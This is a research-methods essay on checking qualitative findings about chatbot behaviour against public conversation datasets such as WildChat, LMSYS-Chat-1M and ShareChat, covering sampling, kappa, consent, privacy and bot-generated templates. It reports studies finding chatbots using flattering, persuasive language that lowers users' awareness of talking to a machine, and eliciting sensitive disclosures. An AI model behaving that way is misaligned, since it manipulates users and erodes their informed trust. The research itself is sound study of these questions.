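# Checking qualitative findings about AI behaviour against public conversation datasets

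## What triangulation adds to a qualitative study of AI behaviour

Triangulation means checking a finding with a second source or method whose weaknesses differ from those of the first. Social scientists have used it since the 1950s, often to compare interviews with survey statistics. It also suits research on chatbots and other AI systems, because some of the richest accounts of how these systems interact with people come from qualitative studies. These studies interpret a small number of interviews, cases or transcripts in depth, but they do not establish how common their findings are. Researchers can now investigate this using conversation datasets, which are released collections of real exchanges between people and AI systems. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes two large ones: WildChat, with a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share, and LMSYS-Chat-1M,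 with another million across 25 models.

### What a small study can and cannot establish

Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, followed 24 adults who turned to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or a similar product for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, the participants filled in a diary after each such conversation and could attach the transcript. One of the researchers then interviewed each participant for 25 to 75 minutes. The team closely read the resulting 92 diary entries, 75 transcripts and 24 interviews and sorted them into themes, which they revised several times. In the transcripts, they found that the AI's language was uniformly personalised, positive and persuasive. This style seemed to help people build trust and to discourage them from remembering that they were talking to a machine.

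A questionnaire would probably have missed this, since its author has to think of a behaviour before asking about it. Close reading lets a researcher notice a behaviour nobody was looking for and follow how it develops over a conversation. The diaries and interviews add what the exchange meant to the person in it, including how they took the warm sentence. A chat log alone would not show this.

Findings of this kind often concern emergent behaviour, meaning regular behaviour that an AI system's makers did not specify and that people notice in use. (Machine-learning researchers also use "emergent" in a different sense, for abilities that appear as models grow.) The label is usually provisional because outsiders rarely know everything a company specified. For example, a warm tone could be an accident of training or a product decision.

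Data from the 24 participants cannot establish prevalence, the share of messages, conversations or users in which a behaviour occurs. The most obvious reason is how they were selected. Volpato and colleagues advertised through university platforms, social media and word of mouth, and 178 people expressed interest. Of these, 61 met the criteria, 32 consented and 24 finished. All 24 already used AI frequently for emotional support, none were taking mental health medication, and they chose which transcripts to share. The researchers warn that their results do not generalise beyond the population they recruited.

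A small sample is a problem even when it is drawn at random. Volpato and colleagues report themes that apply to at least a quarter of participants, or 6 of 24. In a random sample, 6 of 24 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 45% (95% confidence interval). Small samples also often miss rare behaviour entirely. If one user in a hundred encounters a behaviour, 79% of random samples of 24 will include no such user.

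### Where the idea comes from

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring the same trait with different tests and treating agreement between the scores as a sign of validity. Kelle's *Sociological Explanations between Micro and Macro* (2001) traces how the idea then moved from psychological testing into sociology. Norman Denzin, its best-known advocate there, argued in the 1970s that every method has its own weaknesses and that researchers should check methods against one another. His later encyclopedia entry, *Triangulation* (2015), lists four things a researcher can vary: the data, the investigators, the theory or the method. Checking an interview finding against the WildChat dataset varies the data and usually the method.

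Triangulation cannot correct a weakness that both analyses share. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. One researcher identified themes by hand in 105 people's written answers, GPT-4 extracted themes from all 404, and the two sets overlapped substantially. Liu and colleagues call this triangulation, and it tests whether the researcher's themes hold across the full sample. But both analyses use the same survey answers. If people misremember why they began talking to a chatbot, the researcher and GPT-4 will find the same wrong reasons. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) addresses this problem by pairing users' survey answers with automatic classifiers run on their conversations, because what people report may differ from what they do.

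### Agreement, added detail and conflict

According to Kelle, qualitative and quantitative results can lead to the same conclusion, supplement each other by covering different aspects of a subject, or contradict each other.

Kelle warns that two results may agree because both are right or because both are wrong in the same way. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) points out that WildChat's users knew in advance that their conversations would be shared, which may have changed what they typed. Volpato's diarists also knew that researchers would read what they uploaded. If both sources contained little about some embarrassing topic, their agreement would be weak evidence that people seldom raise it with a chatbot, because the same reticence could explain both gaps.

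Kelle's examples from German research on careers show most clearly how triangulation adds detail. In one project, almost a quarter of the young people who had trained as industrial mechanics were back in education four to five years later. School qualifications explained a similar pattern among bank employees, but not this one. Interviews explained it better. The mechanics had gone from prestigious training into routine jobs, and those who wanted self-fulfilment from work were the ones who left to study.

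In another of the projects, women who had trained shortly after the Second World War, and their husbands, said the women's decisions about paid work resulted from negotiations within the marriage. The statistics showed that the occupation a woman had trained for strongly shaped her career, yet no couple mentioned it. People do not normally compare their own situation with situations they were never in, which Kelle calls structural nearsightedness. Chatbot users have the same limitation, so someone who has used only one assistant, for one kind of problem, can describe its flattery vividly but cannot tell whether it is typical.

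When the two kinds of evidence conflict, the larger one is not necessarily right. Kelle describes a survey of East German graduates in which around 60% named the official allocation authority as a source of information when they looked for work. This suggested that state control of careers worked rather well. But the interviews showed people using the formal procedures to pursue their own plans, and Kelle concludes that the survey had given an incorrect picture. Likewise, a near-zero count in a chat dataset might mean that a behaviour is rare, that the definition did not cover it, or that the dataset does not include the people who encounter it.

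Researchers also disagree about whether triangulation can check a finding at all. Denzin came to hold that nobody can capture objective reality, that different methods will always yield different pictures, and that triangulation is an alternative to validation which adds breadth and depth. Kelle takes a middle position that seems more useful here: two results can validate or refute each other only if they concern the same phenomenon. Volpato's claim that AI replies are uniformly positive and persuasive concerns text, and WildChat contains text of the same sort, so the dataset can support the claim or count against it. Volpato's further claim, that such replies discourage people from remembering they are talking to a machine, concerns what happens in people's minds. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) caution in *Long-term Measurements* that scores a model infers from a person's writing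 are at best weak, context-specific approximations of psychological traits. A dataset can therefore add detail to this second claim, but it would be a stretch to call the result confirmation.

### Four questions to put to a dataset

Asking whether a finding holds up in WildChat involves several questions: whether the behaviour occurs elsewhere, how often it occurs, under what conditions, and in which models. Answering one of them does not answer the others.

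Showing that a pattern also occurs elsewhere takes the least evidence, since a few clear cases from different people are enough. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) looks for a single pattern in WildChat, LMSYS Chat and ShareChat. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses WildChat to repeat analyses that its researchers first ran on Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, which they could not release. A pattern found in datasets from different products is unlikely to be a quirk of one product's users, but it could still be rare in all of them.

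Estimating how often a behaviour occurs requires a sample that nobody selected for containing it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, studied what sensitive information people disclose to ChatGPT. From 50,496 public chats, they used software to find the roughly 30,000 that contained personal information, oversampled the chats densest in it, and kept drawing until no new themes appeared, which gave them 200 chats. This is a sensible way to discover kinds of disclosure, but percentages of those 200 chats are meaningless as rates. By contrast, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) draws 100,000 WildChat conversations at random, after excluding non-English chats, immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. Its percentages estimate rates in what remained of WildChat, but not among ChatGPT users at large,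 whom WildChat does not represent, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes.

Whether a study counts users or conversations can change the measured prevalence of a behaviour as much as the choice of sample does. If 95 of 100 users have one conversation each and the other five have 20 each, a behaviour that appears in every conversation of those five and nowhere else has a prevalence of 5% by user and 51% by conversation. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports a similar share of single-conversation users in WildChat, nearly 95%.

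An overall rate can also hide the conditions that produce a behaviour. Suppose an assistant flatters people in 40% of conversations about personal distress and never otherwise, and one conversation in 50 is about distress. The rate across the whole dataset would be 0.8%, which is compatible with the interviews even though it would seem to refute them. Comparing two datasets does not by itself identify the conditions either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were mostly evaluating models, while WildChat's users brought everyday tasks and had longer conversations. If flattery were more common in WildChat, the cause could be the task, the length of the conversation, the user or the model.

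The million-conversation version of WildChat ends in May 2024 and consists mainly of exchanges with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Finding Volpato's persuasive style there would show that those older OpenAI models had it too, but not whether Gemini or Claude does.

### Turning a finding into labels

Researchers have to define what they are counting before they count it. A code is a defined category, such as "the reply praises the user's idea before assessing it". A codebook contains the codes and the rules for applying them, including how to handle borderline cases. A label is one code applied to one text. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) builds a codebook from a reading of a sample of students' messages, has a language model apply it to the full set of logs, and checks the model's labels against human judgement.

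Whether the definitions are clear enough is something researchers can measure. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 50 conversations independently, calculated how well they agreed, discussed the differences and then wrote down criteria. The usual measure for two labellers is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

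Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their own usual rate. Suppose two people check 100 replies for flattery. Both say yes to 10, both say no to 80, and each says yes to 5 that the other says no to. They agree on 90 replies, so $p_o$ = 0.90. Each says yes 15% of the time, so $p_e$ = 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. The correction matters because a labeller who said no to everything would agree with either of them on 85 of the 100 replies, but with a kappa of 0.

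Kappa measures only consistency, so two labellers who misread the code in the same way will still agree closely. Kelle raises the same concern, on a larger scale, about converging results.

### How much of this researchers actually do

Few published studies appear to run the whole sequence, from interviews through a codebook to a count in a public conversation dataset. Most do only part of it. For *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), three researchers turned themes into a codebook, tested it on 200 new posts and had GPT-4o-mini label 22,374 posts by users of the companion service Character.AI. This greatly increases the scale, but the posts are people's descriptions of chatbots and are as selective as interviews. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* analyses real chats, but it applies the codebook to the same logs the codebook was developed from. *User Misconceptions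 of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) covers the dataset stage by searching WildChat for signs that people misunderstand what a coding chatbot can do.

Zhang and colleagues probably come closest to this kind of triangulation, though they started with the public data. They coded 200 public chats for what people disclosed, then interviewed 19 users about why. In some of the chats, users revealed more and more sensitive information as ChatGPT asked for it, and the researchers conclude from the study as a whole that human-like interaction encourages disclosure. The chats and interviews supplement each other well, but the study lacks a count of how often the chatbot asks for such information in a random sample of conversations.

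## How the public chat datasets were collected and what they record

Companies hold most of the conversations that people have with chatbots and rarely release them. Academic researchers built WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M by offering people a free chatbot in return for the transcripts. ShareChat instead gathered conversations that people had already made public. The collection method affects who is in the data, what they talk about and what a researcher can count.

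### Collecting the conversations

WildChat began in April 2023, when researchers at the Allen Institute for AI put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing machine-learning models and datasets. One ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, both accessed through OpenAI's API, which lets outside software use its models. According to the institute's project page, users needed no account and gave no personal details, but had to let the researchers keep their chats. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) reports that the researchers joined individual records into conversations by matching chat histories, IP addresses and request headers (technical details a browser sends with each message). They then removed personal information with automated software, replaced each IP address with a hash and kept an approximate location. *WildChat*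 (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, counts over 2.5 million turns in the first release, where a turn is one user message and its reply.

The researchers kept the chatbots running, and their next release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to 31 July 2025. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the standard version leaves out 1.54 million conversations labelled as toxic, which brings it down to 3.2 million. About 331,000 of those are duplicates, and another 759,000 also appear in the first release, WildChat-1M, which leaves roughly 2.1 million new conversations. Because of this overlap, someone who finds a behaviour in both releases may be treating the same chats as two separate confirmations.

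The newer conversations are with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and the o1 reasoning models, and *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) identifies GPT-4.1-mini as the newest of these. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini account for 90% of conversations. This figure probably covers only the newer conversations, since about a quarter of the distinct conversations come from WildChat-1M, which used older models.

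WildChat-4.8M seems to be the latest release of WildChat conversations, and Suh and Chang were still using it in October 2026. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that collection continues through a free chatbot that runs on GPT-5. For *WildChat-50M*, Feuer and Hegde had more than 50 open-weight models answer prompts from the existing WildChat, so the dataset adds no new users.

The LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations collected between April and August 2023 from a website run by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities. The site hosted a demonstration of Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online, and Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. Visitors could chat with a single model, with two anonymous models picked at random, or with two models of their choice.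 The service was free and required no registration. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations containing personal information but otherwise did little cleaning. They deliberately kept repeated text and the 5% of conversations that OpenAI's moderation software flagged as unsafe, so that others could study them.

The team considered publishing new batches every quarter. The closest thing to an update is Arena Human Preference 140K, which Suh and Chang describe as containing 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, with the transcripts of the competing answers. Each record is one vote from a session that may be longer, so researchers have to regroup the records before counting conversations.

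ShareChat consists of conversations that users of commercial chatbots made public by creating a share link. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, searched for these links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and used an automated browser to open each page and extract the messages. They then removed personal information with software and checked the result with a language model. The dataset has 142,808 conversations, of which 102,740 came from ChatGPT, 17,305 from Perplexity, 14,415 from Grok, 7,402 from Gemini and 946 from Claude. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used a language-filtered version, downloaded in August 2026, with 129,584 conversations.

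| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | April 2023 to July 2025 (first release: to May 2024) | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to October 2025 |
| Conversations | 3,199,860 (first release: about 1 million) | 1,000,000 | 142,808 |
| Users or IP addresses | 1,833,730 hashed IP addresses | 210,479 IP addresses, absent from the released data | Reported only for Perplexity: 4,763 users |
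| Turns per conversation | 1.6 (first release: about 2.5) | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Languages | 76 | 154 or 65, depending on who counted | 95 |
| Models | OpenAI only: GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.1-mini | 25 models, with Vicuna-13B in about half of conversations | Whatever ran ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude |
| Metadata | Time, exact model, language, country and state, hashed IP address, request header, moderation results, sampling settings | Model name, language, moderation results, redaction flag | Varies by platform: times for ChatGPT and Grok; cited sources for Perplexity and Grok |
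| Licence | ODC-By (first release: originally the ImpACT licence) | None named in the paper | CC BY-NC 4.0 |

The WildChat figures are for the standard version of WildChat-4.8M unless otherwise marked in the table. Automated traffic may partly explain the drop in turns per conversation between the two releases. Zheng and colleagues count 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and Yan and colleagues list 65, so the language counts are best treated as rough. The ODC-By licence allows any use that credits the source, while CC BY-NC also rules out commercial use.

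### What researchers can and cannot count

The metadata matter most when a study needs to count people. *RAW* (2026) notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers or timestamps. A researcher who finds 500 examples of flattery there cannot tell whether they involve 500 people or one, or whether the behaviour became more common after a model update. Users cannot be told apart in ShareChat either, except perhaps on Perplexity. Of the three datasets, only WildChat supports even an approximate estimate of the share of users who encounter a behaviour, using hashed IP addresses as a substitute for user identifiers.

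WildChat also records the exact version of the model and its sampling settings, which control how random the replies are. *RAW* reports that nearly every WildChat conversation in its analysis used the same settings. Visitors to the LMSYS site could change theirs, and the release does not record who did, so some of the variation between replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M may come from changed settings.

WildChat-4.8M's toxicity filter also limits counting, and its effect can be large for some topics. The standard version omits every conversation in which either of two automated detectors flagged any turn as toxic. In the English part of WildChat-1M, *AI Fiction in the Wild* classified 195,271 of 573,453 conversations, or 34%, as requests for fiction. Of the 94,870 conversations labelled toxic, 67,744 were requests for fiction. Removing every labelled conversation would reduce fiction's share to 127,527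 of 478,583, or about 27%. Researchers who study sexual roleplay, threats or self-harm should expect much larger losses, because the detectors are designed to flag these subjects. They need the full version, and they should say which version they used.

### How the interface shapes the evidence

WildChat's users typed into a plain text box connected to an OpenAI model. The assistant could not browse the web, use tools, read uploaded files or remember earlier conversations. The dataset therefore cannot be used to confirm or refute interview findings that depend on these features, such as a participant's report that a chatbot brought up something painful from a conversation the week before.

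WildChat also lacks ChatGPT's system prompt, though this is harder to see. A system prompt is a set of instructions that companies usually give the model before the user's first message. The Allen Institute for AI found that GPT-4 sometimes called itself GPT-3 in WildChat but identified itself correctly on ChatGPT's own website, and suggests that a system prompt could explain the difference. A system prompt could also affect tone. If the warm, persuasive style that Volpato and colleagues found in people's transcripts were missing from WildChat, one explanation would be that the style comes from the product rather than the underlying model, in which case the findings from the interviews and the dataset would both be correct.

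In LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people were mostly evaluating models, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early in the conversation. Someone comparing how well two models write an apology has a different stake in the answer from someone who needs to apologise. Researchers can't set these comparisons aside because the release doesn't record which of the three interfaces a conversation came from. The average conversation lasts only two turns, which leaves little room for behaviour that develops gradually.

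The way a reply appears on the screen can affect what people do next. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. The site sometimes streamed a new answer word by word and sometimes showed a stored one all at once. Across 265 texts that appeared both ways, the same text won 57% of decisive votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. In WildChat, they found that users were less likely to continue when server congestion had delayed a reply. A conversation may therefore be short because the servers were busy, not because the user was dissatisfied.

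ShareChat is the only one of the three that preserves conversations from the commercial products themselves, including the sources Perplexity cites and some of the reasoning that Claude and Grok display. Its weakness is selection. People share conversations that were useful, funny or alarming, and the links must also reach the Wayback Machine. Yan and colleagues report that moderation software flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. They attribute the lower rate to people choosing what to share, which seems likely, although the two datasets also differ in their products and dates. Selection could instead make some AI behaviours look more common than they are, since people may share a reply because it is absurdly flattering. ShareChat can show that a behaviour occurs in Gemini or Grok, but a percentage calculated from it applies only to conversations that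 people chose to make public.

Suh and Chang tested how much these differences show up in what people type. They took 50,000 English conversations from each dataset, hid the assistant's replies, deleted markers that could reveal the source, such as name placeholders, and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each conversation came from. When choosing among WildChat-1M, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat, the classifier was right 72.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. It was right 68.8% of the time when given only the user's first message.

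Differences in the tasks people bring to each site explain little of the difference between the datasets. When Suh and Chang matched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M on topic, purpose, type of follow-up and length, accuracy at telling the two apart fell only from 78.7% to 74.9%, where chance is 50%. The test cannot identify the cause of the remaining differences, which might be the people, the period or the interface. Matching two datasets on topic therefore does not make them interchangeable.

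### The age and ancestry of the models

WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M record conversations with models that are now several generations old. Suh and Chang used GPT-5.6 to label conversations from both datasets in 2026, but the conversations date from the time of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna. WildChat-4.8M adds about a year of newer models, but only up to GPT-4.1-mini. A finding from interviews in 2026 may concern behaviour that did not exist when people had these conversations, so its absence from the datasets is weak evidence about current products.

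The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are also spread unevenly across its 25 models. Zheng and colleagues count 490,712 conversations with Vicuna-13B, the site's default, but only 7,304 with GPT-4 and 2,241 with Claude 2. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a thousand would appear about twice in the Claude 2 data.

Vicuna's developers trained it to imitate ChatGPT's side of shared conversations, so a habit that appears in both WildChat and Vicuna's conversations may be one that Vicuna copied from ChatGPT. Agreement between the two datasets is better evidence of a general tendency when it holds for models that were not trained to imitate ChatGPT.

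### Consent and personal information

WildChat's consent process was the most explicit. Users had to agree twice, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* quotes the second pop-up: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." LMSYS obtained consent through terms of use that visitors had to accept before chatting. People in ShareChat had made their conversations public but had not agreed to take part in research. Yan and colleagues got ethics board approval, collected only pages that anyone could open without logging in, and prohibit attempts to identify the users. ShareChat users gave the least explicit consent, but they were also the least likely to be writing with researchers in mind.

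People who agree to share their chats do not necessarily expect strangers to read about their divorce. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 English WildChat conversations, one per hashed IP address, and searched them with commercial software that detects names, email addresses and other identifying details. More than 70% contained at least one such detail, and the software correctly flagged a passport number. WildChat's makers had already removed some personal information with Microsoft Presidio, but this rule-based tool often missed details that were not neatly formatted. Identifying details turned up in unexpected places, including 48% of translation requests, since people paste in whole letters and emails.

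Some of the detections behind the 70% figure are not personal information. Names were among the most common detections, and many WildChat users ask for stories, so some of those names belong to invented people. The software also mistook pieces of computer code for web addresses and organisations. But detectors also miss a great deal, including sensitive subjects that identify nobody by themselves, such as sexual preferences and drug use. Mireshghallah and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for such subjects and found them in almost 15% of conversations. They checked 20 positive labels for each subject by hand, and 87% were correct on average. This check would not reveal cases GPT-4 had overlooked.

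Mireshghallah and colleagues notified WildChat's maintainers before publishing. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, the maintainers then took steps to remove the additional information, so the 2024 figures describe an earlier version of the data. For WildChat-4.8M, the maintainers also scanned for exposed secrets, which would include the access keys Mireshghallah and colleagues had found in pasted code. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports that some users have since asked for their conversations to be removed and that the latest version leaves them out. Explicit material, toxic material and personal details remain common.

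The user's consent also does not cover everyone whose words appear in the conversation. Someone who pastes in a colleague's email and asks for a reply can agree to publish their own words, but the colleague never saw the consent pop-up. Removing personal information is the only protection such people have, and Mireshghallah and colleagues show how incomplete that removal can be.

### The case for using the data, and how to quote it

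*AI Fiction in the Wild* makes the most direct argument for studying WildChat despite these problems. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, but nearly all the evidence about how they use them belongs to companies with little reason to publish the awkward parts. The authors labelled 10% of English conversations in WildChat-1M as sexually explicit, and they note that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention erotic content. They acknowledge that users may not have read or understood the agreement and that some risk remains, but think explicit consent and the public's need to know outweigh that risk. They did not seek approval from their university's ethics board because the data were already public.

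That argument is convincing for counting, but publishing individual conversations needs further justification because a quotation can lead back to a person. The Allen Institute provides a search tool for WildChat, so a reader can search for a distinctive sentence, find the full conversation, and then use the hashed IP address to find others from the same connection. Together, these conversations can reveal someone's employer, town and illness, even if each message is harmless alone. Some studies increase this risk for good methodological reasons. For example, *The Garden of Forking Prompts* links chats from different IP addresses when the same person seems to have written them.

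Researchers have dealt with this in different ways, and *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI, notes that the literature on the ethical use of chatbot data is still emerging. Mireshghallah and colleagues print real examples with names and other identifying details changed. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports only aggregate patterns. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* publishes its labels without the messages and includes just two de-identified excerpts. The linked data from *The Garden of Forking Prompts* work only with the official WildChat release, so they should not become a separate copy of conversations that users have since withdrawn.

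Paraphrasing offers more protection than changing names. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' Reddit posts about companion chatbots, rewords its quotations so that nobody can find the teenagers by searching for an exact phrase. This is harder in a study of AI behaviour, where the system's exact wording may be the finding. Quoting the assistant while paraphrasing the user can still expose the user, because the assistant's words are in the same searchable record. For sensitive conversations, a safer option is to write a new example that shows the same behaviour, tell readers that it is invented, and give other researchers the conversation identifiers on request.

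## Whose conversations the datasets contain

WildChat's users chose a free chatbot on a website for machine-learning developers over ChatGPT, so they are probably not typical. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests they may have chosen it because it needed no login, had looser usage limits, or was available in countries where ChatGPT is banned. About a quarter of the IP addresses in the first release were in Russia or China. Mireshghallah and colleagues add that the set-up may have encouraged people to make sensitive or disallowed requests.

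These are guesses about motives. Researchers at Microsoft and Anthropic have produced firmer evidence by comparing WildChat with logs from their own companies' chatbots.

### Bing Copilot users and WildChat users

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat-4.8M with conversations held between April and September 2024 on Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. They drew two Copilot samples. One contained about 1,000 random conversations from each day, to show how use changed overall. The other contained every conversation from 11,905 users, chosen to include roughly 250 users for each number of active days from one to 50 or more. A random sample would have included few heavy users, because most people used Copilot on only a few days. In WildChat, they treated each hashed IP address as a user.

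GPT-4o-mini labelled the purpose and subject of each conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the mix of labels in WildChat and Copilot using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. WildChat's divergence from Copilot users active on 1 to 10 days was 0.34 for purpose and 0.28 for subject. Its divergence from those active on 26 days or more was 0.26 for purpose and 0.19 for subject. WildChat therefore resembles Copilot's heavy users more than its light ones, but matches neither group. Creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations even among WildChat's least active users, compared with 3.5% among Copilot's light users and 6.4% among its heavy users.

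Copilot is also a skewed baseline. At the start of the study, 62.4% of its users' tasks were simple factual lookups and another 5.3% were attempts to reach a website, as one might expect from a chatbot inside a search engine. A comparison with ChatGPT's own traffic might show a smaller gap.

Some trends appeared in both datasets and others did not. The percentages below compare the first and last ten days of the period studied.

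| | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | Rose from 6.1% to 11.6% of tasks | Rose from 22.8% to 55.3% |
| Looking up simple facts | Fell from 62.4% to 49.2% | Fell from 32.2% to 16.6% |
| Task completion | Rose slightly | Rose slightly |
| Gathering information for a task | Rose from 12.7% to 19.2% | Fell from 22.7% to 11.3% |
| Messages per conversation | Rose about 1.5-fold | Fell slightly |
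| Heavy users compared with light users | More conversations per day, longer conversations, more completed tasks | Little difference beyond the first few active days |
| Individual users' habits | Changed little | Changed little |
| Variety of tasks over a user's time | Fell by about 10–30% | Rose for light and middling users, no significant change for heavy users |

Individual Copilot users changed little, so the overall trends came mostly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. If an assistant's replies seem to become warmer between two years of a dataset, the cause may be a change in the model, in the people talking to it, or both.

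The shared rise in task completion is the weakest of these results. Hicke and Tomlinson each labelled 300 WildChat conversations as completed, partially completed or not completed, skipping those not in English. They agreed on 62%, with a kappa of 0.25. Both used "completed" so often that they would have agreed on about 49% by chance. In 51 of their 97 disagreements, one chose "completed" and the other "not completed", mostly because the user had no concrete task. For example, if a user types "Hi" and the assistant greets them, it is unclear whether the assistant has completed a task.

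GPT-4o-mini agreed with one of the researchers on 52% of labels and with the other on 39%. The sample contained equal numbers of each of the model's three labels, although the model labelled most WildChat conversations "completed". After correcting for this, Hicke and Tomlinson estimate agreement of 72% and 81% across the dataset. However, two labellers who both usually choose "completed" will often agree even if they mean different things by it. Hicke and Tomlinson treat the label as a rough measure of how concrete the task was. The rise in "completed" labels could therefore mean that people made clearer requests, and it is poor evidence that the chatbots became better at completing them.

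### Claude users in 2024

Anthropic earlier compared a million random Claude.ai conversations from one week of October 2024 with WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). It used Clio, a system in which Claude summarises conversations, software groups similar summaries, and Claude names the groups. Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in each of the three datasets.

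The other common uses differed between the three sources. In WildChat, many people asked for prompts to paste into Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what models could or would do, including a large group of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. The Claude.ai sample excluded business customers, and the three sources covered different models and dates, so Tamkin and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from who the users were. Still, if assistants refuse unusually often in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the first explanation to consider is the kind of requests it contains.

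### Templates and bots

Most of the Midjourney requests use one prompt that went viral in 2023, in which the user tells ChatGPT to act as a prompt generator and turn the user's idea into a detailed description for Midjourney. Hicke and Tomlinson count 145,547 conversations in WildChat-4.8M that begin with the same version of this prompt.

An even larger group of 200,698 conversations begins by telling the model that it is an AI named Zexy in a "Blockman Go group". The prompt instructs the model to be conversational and add emoji to seem more playful. *A paradox of AI fluency* suggests that someone was using WildChat's free service to run an online bot, and that the later messages in each conversation came from different people. A researcher looking for playful or overfamiliar replies would find a huge number here, all resulting from one operator's instruction.

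Hicke and Tomlinson call a conversation "templated" if at least 100 conversations share its first 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which account for 39% of WildChat-4.8M. The ten most common include prompts for producing synthetic training data, describing films in Russian, checking whether a text is a job advertisement, and translating recipes into French. Much of this traffic probably came from software that used WildChat as a free substitute for OpenAI's paid API. All of the ten most common templates except the Midjourney prompt surged after September 2024.

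The 39% figure depends heavily on the definition. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* filtered the new English conversations in WildChat-4.8M by looking for frequently repeated seven-word strings, and removed 768,835 of the 1,016,665 conversations (76%). Using a similar method on WildChat, *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found a single template that appeared in 81,196 conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M has the same problem, though nobody seems to have measured it as carefully. When Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 of its English conversations into 20 topics, two topics contained many near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted.

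Templates can also distort comparisons between languages. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) reports that over half of the 15,000 WildChat interactions labelled German begin with the same request for ten keywords. Some WildChat interactions labelled Japanese contain Chinese text because the labelling software misidentified the language.

### How one automated user creates a trend

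Suppose 1,000 people each have one conversation with a chatbot every month, and the chatbot flatters 100 of them. In February, someone connects a bot that prompts the chatbot to be enthusiastic about everything, so the chatbot flatters the bot every time.

| Month | Conversations with people | Of which flattering | Conversations with the bot | Measured rate of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
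| February | 1,000 | 100 | 250 | 28% |
| March | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 55% |

Flattery appears to have increased more than fivefold, although nothing has changed for the human users. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Counting users instead of conversations corrects this if the bot has a single address, because the March rate is then 101 of 1,001 users, or 10.1%. If the bot uses a new address for each conversation, the rate by user is also 55%.

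Something similar happened in *A paradox of AI fluency*, which used a language model to rate how skilfully people used AI in about 1,000 random English conversations from each of 27 months. Midjourney and Blockman prompts made up 22% of the sample. The model rated the user as moderately skilled in 98% of the Midjourney conversations, so when those prompts disappeared after September 2024, moderately skilled users seemed to become less common. The Blockman prompts, which began in spring 2025, produced a sharp rise in users with minimal skill, but the rise was much gentler when those prompts were excluded.

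*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* may contain another example. It reports that self-expression, a category that includes chitchat and role play, was generally below 10% of Australian conversations until late 2024 but reached 60% in June 2025. The paper suggests that people were using the chatbot more broadly as they got to know it. But June 2025 falls in the Blockman period, and the paper's method section describes no filter for templates. The Blockman prompts cannot explain the whole increase, because self-expression had already reached 34% in January, before they began. Counting the templates in the Australian conversations would show how much of the increase came from them.

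### Why an IP address is not a person

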